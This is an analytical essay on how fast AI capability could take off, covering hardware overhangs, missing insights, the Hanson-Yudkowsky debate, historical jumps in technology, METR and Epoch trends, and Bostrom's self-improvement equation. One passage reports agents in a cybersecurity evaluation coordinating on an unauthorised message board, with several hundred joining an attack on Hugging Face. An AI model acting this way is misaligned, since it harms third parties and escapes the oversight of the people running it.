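Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor completes about two billion cycles. Signals travel at up to 120 metres a second along nerves and can travel at the speed of light between processors. These figures suggest that a machine's thinking speed could keep rising long after a brain's would have stopped. They don't establish how fast the machine would think, since a program may need an enormous number of operations for each step of reasoning.

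Copying is a simpler advantage, because the owner of a trained program can duplicate it along with all it has learned, whereas a newborn child has to learn everything again. Bostrom noted in 1998 that once one AI had mastered a field, later ones could load its program or its connection strengths and immediately perform as well. In the 2014 book he imagined a billion copies pooling their memories every hour.

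In 2015, Yampolskiy gave a longer list of reasons why AI systems might succeed at improving AI where human programmers had failed. They could work without sleep or holidays, know all published research, carry out long chains of reasoning, and share ideas without putting them into words. People could copy and edit them, and add memory or new senses, including one for reading source code. He also expected copies to cooperate with little overhead and to be free of human biases.

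The items on this list would arrive at different times. A machine could work through the night, and its owners could copy it, from the first day. New senses and changes to its design would take further research. Freedom from bias is a guess, and it is doubtful for systems that learn from human writing.

### Worked example: how many copies?

This example uses assumed figures. A developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, so the machines perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The finished model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token takes 4 × 10¹¹ operations and a copy writes ten tokens a second, each copy needs 4 × 10¹² operations a second. When training ends, the same machines could therefore run about 14 million copies at full utilisation.

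The number of minds the cluster could run depends heavily on how much computing each one needs, and estimates of that vary widely. Sotala, in a separate paper on the advantages of digital minds, cites an estimate of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations a second for an upload, a simulation of a particular person's brain.

| What one copy is assumed to need | Operations a second | Copies on the same machines |
|---|---|---|
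| The language model in the example | 4 × 10¹² | About 14 million |
| A human brain, on the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate | 10¹⁴ | About 580,000 |
| A human brain, on Bostrom's upper estimate of 1998 | 10¹⁷ | About 580 |
| An upload, low estimate | 10¹⁸ | About 58 |
| An upload, high estimate | 10²⁵ | None at normal speed |

Some earlier counts were so low because they were based on estimates of the brain's computing power. AI Impacts' *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* used median estimates and found that all the computers then in existence would have provided only a hundred or a thousand extra minds. A company could hire about that many people for a few hundred million dollars a year.

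The figure of 14 million copies rests on several optimistic assumptions. Full utilisation here means that the machines run copies as efficiently as they handled training, but chips that generate text often spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating. At a tenth of that efficiency, there would be 1.4 million copies. The developer would also have to hand over the whole cluster, though it would probably want some machines for its customers and for training the next model. If it had rented the cluster, it would have to keep paying the rent.

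The most doubtful assumption is that ten tokens a second equal one person's thinking. A model may write thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that a person reaches in a moment, and a model of human quality may need far more computation per token. If it needed a hundred times more, the count would fall to about 140,000. But copies can work all 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee.

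### Many copies and one better mind

Fourteen million copies of a program can do fourteen million separate tasks, but a task too hard for one copy may be too hard for all of them. Bostrom illustrates how numbers can help by imagining a planet with a million times Earth's population. If one in every ten billion people born is someone like Newton or Einstein, the planet has 700,000 of them alive at once, and science advances very rapidly. Copies of one program would not bring this benefit, because if the original lacks Newton's ability, every copy lacks it too, and all of them start with the same blind spots.

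Bostrom thought that some problems can't be split into parts for separate workers to solve and check. For example, he doubted that an office full of hack writers could write a book as good as Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. Computing power would also limit copies doing AI research, since they would have to share it with their own experiments.

The owners could instead run fewer copies faster. With the same computing power, the cluster in the example could run 1.4 million copies at 100 tokens a second. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group that worked through Bostrom's book, argues that a single fast system can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well, including trying different approaches one after another. But a faster mind of ordinary quality may just reach the same dead end sooner. The owners also couldn't turn the whole cluster into one mind 14 million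 times as fast, because an ordinary language model has to finish one token before it starts the next.

### Would the resources still be unused?

The reading group raised the main objection in 2014, in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*. A participant asked why a human-level machine that reads extremely fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet, since it would have needed practice to learn to read. Similarly, if computers are cheap and more of them help, developers should have bought more long before their program reached human level. The overhangs would be huge if an AI appeared fully formed, but developers struggling towards human level will use whatever helps.

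A later comment added that overhangs are "one-off events". A project that found a thousand times more computing power lying idle would gain ten doublings very quickly, but after that it could expand only as fast as manufacturers made new chips. An overhang could produce a jump, but something else would have to sustain the growth.

One participant replied that programs below some level might be unable to use text at all, so it would go unused until just before the jump, but admitted that someone would then have to explain why the ability to read arrives so suddenly. Another reply was that a human-level AI might earn or steal the money for more computers. That could transform a project run by nine people in a basement, but it would matter much less to one with a government's budget.

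*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* takes the hardware objection further, arguing that any promising AI would already be running on about as much hardware as its developers could plausibly provide, since they would not "leave money on the table". Testing and tuning the AI would then be slow because computers would be scarce.

For much of the twentieth century, though, AI researchers left most of the world's computing power unused because they couldn't afford it. Bostrom's 1998 paper quotes Moravec's account of how their budgets shrank. They had access to $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. If someone had written a human-level program on one of those workstations, there would have been an enormous hardware overhang.

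Today's leading models were built the way the objection describes. Their developers used some of the largest computer clusters in the world and trained the models on much of the available text while they were still well below human level at most tasks. Bostrom imagined a machine that would learn to understand first and read the library afterwards, and that order now looks wrong. He did allow for something similar with hardware, writing in the book that the first human-level machine might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, which nobody could scale up cheaply. He gave this as a reason not to rule out a slow takeoff.

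A stronger reply from the reading group is that if reasoning is the last of an AI's abilities to reach human level, the AI will be well beyond humans overall when it does, even if the developers have left nothing unused. But that need not involve a sudden jump, because people would have seen its memory and knowledge at work for years, and its reasoning might improve gradually.

### What may remain in 2026

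Training a model takes much more computing power than running it, which still leaves some overhang. Each training run ends with a cluster that can run a great many copies of the new model, so this overhang returns every time. But the developer could already run many copies of the previous model, so it gains only the difference in quality. That gain is modest if the old model was nearly as good. But if the old model needed a person's help every hour and the new one doesn't, millions of copies that were of little use could become useful at the same time.

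Developers already run agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, in large groups. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a single cybersecurity evaluation in July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. This is some evidence that agents can organise themselves in large numbers, as Bostrom and Yampolskiy expected, though about 500 did not take part. The group was far smaller than the 14 million copies in the example, but one evaluation gives little idea of how many agents OpenAI could run at once.

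Running copies of an AI system costs money. The ARC Prize Foundation put the cost of running Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 per task, so a million such tasks would cost about $520,000. A large company could easily afford that, and the price of a given ability may fall further. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected new versions of AI software to need less hardware. If a new version needed a tenth as much, its owners could run ten times as many copies on the same hardware.

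Buying a thousand times more hardware would be much harder for a leading developer than it would have been for Bostrom's program on a personal computer. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, not all of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*. Even if their spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would take about four years to increase tenfold. Cheaper chips would make computing power grow faster, but the increase would still take years.

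There is less unused text than unused hardware. Private records remain, and a model with better comprehension might learn more from books already used to train earlier models. Practical experience may matter more than either. A reading-group participant argued that people learn mainly by trying things and thinking about what went wrong, and estimated that training a chief hardware designer takes about twenty years beyond childhood. Copies of a model working in a million jobs could pool their experience and greatly shorten that time, but customers, laboratories and factories would still limit the speed of many of those jobs.

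A hardware overhang could also grow back. *Superintelligence 27* summarises a later chapter in which Bostrom argues that faster hardware progress makes a larger overhang likely, and so a faster explosion. Stalled software would have the same effect if companies kept building data centres. If computing power grew 77% a year for four years, the next big improvement in software could use roughly ten times as much of it.

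## Could one missing component cause a jump?

A program that can't exploit an overhang might need only a small change to do so. Suppose that performance at some job is the product of five abilities, each scored from 0 to 1. A system that scores 0.9 on four of them but 0.01 on the fifth, long-term memory, performs at about 0.007. Raising its memory score to 0.9 would raise its performance to 0.59, about ninety times as high. If performance were instead the average of the five scores, the same improvement would only raise it from 0.72 to 0.90.

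These figures are invented, but they show what the argument for a jump requires. The abilities must depend on each other so heavily that one weak ability makes the rest much less effective, and the missing ability must arrive all at once. If developers instead doubled the memory score with each release, the same increase would take six or seven releases.

### The last insight

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a case in which programmers miss one key insight for a long time while they perfect every other part of an AI. Once somebody has that insight, the AI might jump from below human level to far above it without passing through the levels in between.

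He also described a system that combines specialised methods with a general reasoner and uses whichever gives the better answer. While the reasoner is worse than the specialised methods, improving it does not improve the system. Once it overtakes them, the whole system improves as fast as the reasoner does. In this second case the trend bends but does not jump, because the reasoner and the specialised methods are equally good at the moment it overtakes them.

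The argument that one last insight could cause a jump would apply equally well to any large project. Any such project might turn out to be missing only a single idea, but few do, and the argument gives no reason specific to intelligence why AI would be an exception.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that poor long-term memory or an inability to keep learning may be holding back today's AIs. Something may "click" once developers fix this, they say, though they think a dozen factors could be the missing piece. Their main evidence is the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and they acknowledge that whatever caused that gap may not cause a similar jump in AI.

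One recent result looks a little like the effect of adding a missing component. Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 only when it ran with OpenAI's features for managing context, which control what information the model keeps available as it works. The model was the same with and without them. But this is a single test, and it doesn't establish how much they would help with other work.

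### Critical sizes

Von Neumann's argument for a critical level of complexity, given in lectures at Illinois in December 1949, starts from a contradiction. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another needs a complete description of it as well as instructions for the work. Each generation of machines should therefore be simpler than the last, yet living things have descended from vastly simpler ancestors.

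He concluded that both observations are correct, on different sides of the critical level. By "complication" he meant the ability to do difficult and involved things, but he thought a crude count of parts would give a similar result. For machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, he guessed that the critical number of parts would be in the millions. Above that number, the building of machines by machines could become "explosive" if properly arranged. He warned that all this would remain vague until someone defined complication correctly. A later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, formalizes the idea and proves that in most cases offspring have less capacity to generate others than their parents did, and that a threshold exists.

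Von Neumann's threshold concerns construction, though according to *From Idea to Reality* he wanted the growing complexity to lead eventually to machines that could solve difficult problems. The history of life also gives little support to the idea of a fast explosion. By his reasoning, organisms have been above the threshold for as long as they have been evolving into more complicated ones, yet they took billions of years to produce anything as intelligent as a human.

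Yudkowsky prefers a comparison with a nuclear pile. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In a December 2008 post, Yudkowsky compared a pile with a k of 0.9994 to one with a k of 1.0006. The two piles would be almost identical, but after about 1,155 generations the first would have half as many neutrons as it started with and the second twice as many.

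*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi crossed this threshold on 2 December 1942, in a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. He ordered a control rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before he shut the pile down. If k had been about 0.65% higher, the pile would have run out of control.

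The radioactivity in Fermi's pile never jumped, however. Past the threshold, the reaction grew instead of dying out, but each doubling took two minutes. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies the same distinction to AI that speeds up its own development. It points out that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, though from outside it could look much like one.

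The pile is better evidence that a slightly worse version of something can be nearly worthless. At a k of 0.9994, Fermi's pile could not have sustained a chain reaction. It is unclear whether AI has any number that works like k. Fermi could predict the threshold because he had a theory of what happened inside the pile, and Yudkowsky and Soares stress that nobody understands AI nearly so well. That ignorance makes it impossible to rule out a threshold, but it is also a reason not to be confident that there is one.

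### Hanson and the thousands of small insights

The longest argument over this question took place on a blog in late 2008, between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local" increase in capability. "Fast" meant weeks or hours, and "local" meant that one AI would end up far ahead of everything else. He noted that most critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local".

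Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool. It plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve the set again, and keep everything secret until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers in this way. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not seem to make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed.

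Hanson argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" that build up across a large community of makers and users. He therefore didn't think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, and he doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference. In 2010 he made a similar point about cities. New York's land was worth trillions of dollars because of how the city was organised, yet nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and build one suddenly worth far more than all the others. He thought that cities work mostly because people get a lot of details right, and that the same was true of minds.

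Hanson also listed conditions that would let one competitor pull far ahead. A product's quality varies more between firms when it depends on a few crucial choices, and less when firms can copy each other or have to buy from each other. If useful ideas leak, no single firm will keep a missing component to itself for long. The whole industry could still jump together, though, so only his claim about thousands of small insights counts against the jump itself.

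Yudkowsky replied that some insights make a whole range of problems easier at once, as calculus did in physics. He and Hanson also disagreed about Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team had spent years entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson admired it, and reasoned that a sudden leap from a better design is less plausible if knowledge matters more than the design of the system that holds it. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge, because facts are useless without the algorithms that give them meaning.

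Language models support part of each view. As Yudkowsky would have expected, they learn by a general method and don't rely on facts entered by hand. But they need enormous amounts of human writing to learn from, and many engineers have improved them in small ways, which is closer to Hanson's account. Hanson has also been right so far about ideas leaking between companies, since several now have models of broadly similar ability.

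### Christiano and the slightly worse version

Christiano took up the gradualist case in "Takeoff speeds", published in February 2018. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out how to build, so someone will normally build it first. Very powerful AI should therefore come before incredibly powerful AI, and it would already change the world. For example, if the best AI could double the economy in a year, a somewhat weaker one might make it grow by half in a year, and he expected the weaker one to arrive years earlier.

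This is an argument against the missing component arriving all at once. Its weak point is assuming that the slightly worse version is useful, which was false of the nuclear pile and would be false of an aeroplane that can fly only nine-tenths of the way across an ocean. AI seems less all-or-nothing in most jobs. A program that writes correct code 80% of the time is worth paying for if someone can check its work, but it is worth much less where nobody can check or where a single mistake could do serious damage.

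Defenders of the jump can also reply that an insight, unlike an engine, has no slightly worse version. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes this view as the possibility that one key insight turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence". But the first use of an insight is often crude. Its discoverers may test it on a small system or combine it badly with the other components, and others then improve on their work. Christiano's argument doesn't settle the important question of how long this crude stage lasts. If it lasts three months, a slightly worse version does exist, but people have very little time to use it.

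Christiano still gives a fast takeoff, by his own definition, about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Jumps in the history of technology

Both sides rely on examples, and anyone can find a few that support their view. AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by collecting many cases and measuring them all in the same way. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) describes the method.

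They looked for technologies that might have advanced suddenly, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each one they chose measures with enough historical data, such as the height of the tallest structure, which gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas. They then extended each trend from past progress and calculated how many years early each new record came. In their example, a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention now takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years.

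A jump counted as large if it equaled at least a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record broke with it. Ten events met both criteria.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
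| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
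| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several of these jumps came from thresholds. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but their speed was irrelevant to crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, was about as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909. With enough range, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. By 1919 aeroplanes were much faster, so years of gradual improvement appeared as a single jump in the speed record for the crossing.

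The missile is a similar case, but it also involves a speed threshold. An unpowered projectile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it had to be far faster than any plane. Grace points out that someone who had watched rockets improve could have predicted this jump. That is encouraging, but it would help only forecasters who knew which trend to watch and where the threshold was.

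Other jumps on the list have little to do with technical breakthroughs. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mostly because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, wanted a ship that large, and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Even the first telegraph cable was slower than a ship for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

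Across the whole set, trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. None of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job had a jump of a hundred years. An AI's general usefulness is more like these six than like the size of a ship, which counts somewhat against a jump, though six trends is a small sample.

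The superconductor example is relevant to Christiano's argument. In 1986 researchers discovered a new kind of superconductor that worked at around 30 degrees above absolute zero, close to what many had thought was the maximum. It was only modestly better than earlier materials, but a related one worked above 90 degrees the next year. So a slightly worse version did come first, but people had only about a year's notice.

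### What the base rate can tell us about AI

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large and robust jump. Averaged across trends, such jumps happened about once in a thousand years of data, but they accounted for 14% of all progress. AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar trends, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have them. But they studied some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

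Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years' progress. Chess programs improved so smoothly that Grace remarks on a point in 2008 that was only four years ahead of the trend. The other trend was in results from the ImageNet contest, which the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, but AlexNet could be compared with only two earlier years of results.

A more serious problem with applying these numbers to AI is that they measure jumps in years of progress. A jump worth a century of progress in bridge-building makes a bridge perhaps twice as long. If an AI's ability doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. A sudden thousandfold improvement would then be worth only 40 months, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum, yet it would be among the most important events in history.

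The low rate of jumps equal to a century of progress is therefore weak reassurance. In a field that moves so quickly, a jump equal to two or three years of progress would be enough to cause the sort of surprise Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe, and AI Impacts didn't count jumps that small.

Grace also noticed that about 15 of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and that in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a lull while everyone caught up.

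### Abrupt abilities in language models

Language models seemed for a time to be direct evidence of jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In arithmetic, for example, small versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero on sums with two- and three-digit numbers. The score began to rise sharply only in the version with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

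Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo challenged this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the scoring often created the jump. Suppose an answer is ten symbols long, and a model's chance of getting each symbol right rises steadily as models get larger. If a mistake in one symbol doesn't affect the others, the chance of a completely correct answer is the chance for one symbol raised to the tenth power.

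| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who gave marks only for perfect answers would see almost nothing happen between 50% and 70%, and then a rapid climb, while someone who gave partial credit would see steady progress all along. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, most of the abruptness disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. By choosing a harsh enough scoring rule, they created apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any.

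Their work is strong evidence that the models did not suddenly acquire a new component at a certain size. The jumps still matter, because in practice an answer is often useful only if it is completely correct. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one serious error may not run. As with the range of aeroplanes, gradual progress in one quantity can abruptly change what people can do with it. Measuring the underlying quantity may give warning of the change.

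Some abruptness may remain even with better scoring. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of the same small models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't, with few in between. The chance of learning the skill rose gradually with model size, but a developer who trains only one model of each size could see a sudden breakthrough. This is closer to a missing component than anything in the earlier dispute, since an individual model either has the skill or lacks it. But the experiments concern particular skills, and a broad jump would need many of them to appear at the same time.

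### The broad trends since 2023

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, so it is a reasonable place to look for a broad jump. The leading score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch's figures in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and to *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

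Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. This is a large speedup, but no model since then has scored far above the new trend. At the new rate, the score should have risen about 16 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, and it rose 17. In AI Impacts' terms, Astra was less than a month ahead of the trend.

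A new component may have caused the speedup. OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, about five months after Epoch's trend bends, though the date of the bend is approximate. If this kind of training was the cause, it sped up progress without producing a leap, much as the new family of superconductors did in its field. Developers added several other major components between 2023 and 2026, including the ability to use software tools, and none of them broke the trend either. This is decent evidence against a jump from the next component, but it is weaker than it looks because an average over many tests can hide a jump in one important ability, and the data can't show the effect of a component that nobody has found yet.

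METR's measure is easier to interpret. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 reduced the recent figures by up to 20%, and later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

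This is another bend in the curve without an obvious break. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, 2.25 times the January estimate for its predecessor, which was released the previous November. At one doubling every four months, that increase would take nearly five months. It took two and a half, which put the model about two months ahead of the trend, but METR's margin of error is wide enough to account for the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that METR's curve looks incremental but add that steady doubling is not very comforting. A colony of bacteria that doubles every hour takes a day or two to become visible and then only a few more hours to cover the dish.

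Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most work, so METR reports an 80% horizon too, which is always shorter. In a simple model where an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth. An AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could then do tasks of about four hours at 80% reliability, but only ten-minute tasks at 99%. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that METR's 80% horizon doubles about every 4.2 months, so AIs reach a given task length later under the higher standard, but their horizon grows almost as fast.

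Under the same model, an employer who needs an eight-hour job done with 99% reliability must wait until the 50% horizon reaches about 550 hours. From 12 hours, that takes five and a half doublings, or about 22 months. For most of that time the AI would be too unreliable to do the job unsupervised, and then it could do all of it. Many employers with similar standards might start using AI at about the same time, which would feel like a jump to their staff even though METR's curve had stayed smooth.

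However, METR's curve can no longer show whether a jump has happened. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to score, unlike much real work, and too few of them are very long. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned in May 2026 that measurements above that level are unreliable. A model that could do a month's work on its own might score about the same as one that could do three days' work.

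## How self-improvement could feed on itself

Recursive self-improvement could keep speeding up progress for as long as each improvement helped to find the next, whereas adding a missing component could cause a jump only once. In recursive self-improvement, an AI does research on AI. It proposes changes to a model's design or training, writes the code, runs experiments and judges the results. The research produces a better AI, which does better research than its predecessor and so produces a better AI in turn.

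This loop can work without speeding up progress. Suppose that a laboratory's first AI researcher takes 12 months to produce a successor, and that each successor works 50% faster than the one before. If every new model requires the same amount of work, the next three take 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months. If each requires 50% more work than the last, a new model arrives every 12 months. If each requires twice as much work as the last, the next three take 16, 21 and 28 months. Progress therefore speeds up only if the AIs' ability as researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

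### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed this race between ability and difficulty as an equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. O is optimization power, the effort going into making the system more intelligent, weighted by quality so that a good researcher counts for more than a poor one. Bostrom adds up the effort from the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world, including chip designers. R is recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of gain. If ten units of effort a month raise a system's intelligence by two points a month, its recalcitrance is five.

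Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its quantities. He uses it to ask how effort and recalcitrance are likely to change around human-level intelligence.

Bostrom expects the effort that goes into improving the AI to rise in two phases. In the first, most of it still comes from people. A machine that matches an ordinary adult would attract money and recruits, and its developers might work harder. The increase would be largest if the machine took the world by surprise and a small project suddenly became the focus of research everywhere. The second phase begins at the crossover, when the AI itself starts to contribute most of the effort. From then on, the effort going into the next improvement grows in proportion to the system's ability.

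Bostrom is less definite about recalcitrance. He says it might fall mainly because there could be unused computers to run on, text the machine has not yet read, or a single missing insight left to find. He also warns against assuming that the step beyond human level must be harder than the step up to it. His example is the first simulation of a human brain, which might need hundreds of scanning machines. Improving the simulation afterwards would mostly mean changing software, which could be much easier. He expects recalcitrance to rise again once people have made the easy improvements. In other cases it might rise and then fall, as in a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy, the middle is hard and the last pieces are easy again.

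Bostrom's case for a fall in recalcitrance is the weaker half of his argument. Today's developers have already used much of the available text and hardware. A comment below *Superintelligence 6* adds that two of his three arguments about algorithms only explain how observers might mistake low recalcitrance for high. For example, people who see every machine below human level as stupid may not notice one improving quickly. Their mistake would make a takeoff more surprising without making it faster.

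Bostrom points out that a fast takeoff is possible even if recalcitrance rises moderately, as long as effort rises quickly enough.

### How one exponent changes the outcome

Suppose that an AI does all the research on itself, so that effort equals intelligence. If recalcitrance changes as some power of intelligence, Bostrom's equation reduces to

dI/dt = I^a

where the exponent a combines the growth of effort with the change in recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, a is 1. If it rises with the square root of intelligence, a is 0.5, and if it falls at the same rate, a is 1.5. The table starts each case at an intelligence of 1 and measures time in years.

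| Exponent | Intelligence after t years | First doubling | Second doubling | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 18 years | 1,998 years |
| 1 | e^t | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 4.6 years | 13.8 years |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 7.0 months | 5.0 months | 1.8 years | 1.998 years |

When the exponent is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. At exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth, and above 1, each takes less time than the last. The differences eventually become enormous, but the first doubling takes between seven and ten months in all three cases, so someone with a rough measure of ability might not be able to tell early on which case applied.

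The length of a takeoff depends on the starting speed as well as the exponent. If everything happened ten times more slowly, the case with an exponent of 1.5 would take 18 years to reach 100. If everything happened a hundred times faster, the case with an exponent of 0.5 would get there in about 66 days. An accelerating process can therefore lead to a slow takeoff, and one that is losing speed can still surpass every human within a few months.

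### Why the formula reaches infinity

With an exponent of 1.5, the formula gives infinite intelligence after exactly two years. No machine could be infinitely intelligent, so the formula must fail before then. It omits physical limits on computing and the time needed to make chips or train a model. It also assumes that every gain in ability, however small, immediately speeds up the research.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that a true mathematical infinity would require the gains to compound infinitely many times within a finite period. This can happen if growth is continuous, as in the formula, or if it occurs in separate generations that shorten fast enough.

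In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 example of the second kind. Suppose that designers need two years of thinking to double the speed of computers, and that AIs running on those computers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

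If each generation takes some minimum time, speed can't become infinite in a finite time, but this may make little practical difference. In Yudkowsky's example, speed grows about a thousandfold in ten doublings, which take just under 48 months. If each doubling took at least a month, the ten would take 51.5 months. With a six-month minimum, they would take seven years, a real delay but still a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition. Critics are right that nothing grows to infinity, but they still have to show that the limits apply early enough to matter. Yampolskiy's list of obstacles is partly an attempt to find such limits.

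### Bostrom's worked cases

In the simpler of Bostrom's own two cases, recalcitrance is constant and the AI does all the work, so growth is exponential, as in the middle row of the table. He says the doubling time depends on the scenario and might be "mere seconds" if the gains came from better algorithms or an overhang. This is a possibility rather than an estimate, because the equation doesn't determine the doubling time.

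The other case is more dramatic. Before the crossover, people supply a constant amount of effort and the system's ability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of improvements in computer hardware and software. Each doubling is a larger absolute gain than the one before, but it takes the same effort, so recalcitrance must be falling in proportion to the system's ability. Bostrom assumes that it goes on falling in this way after the crossover. If the constant human effort is c, the equation is then

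dI/dt = (c + I) × I

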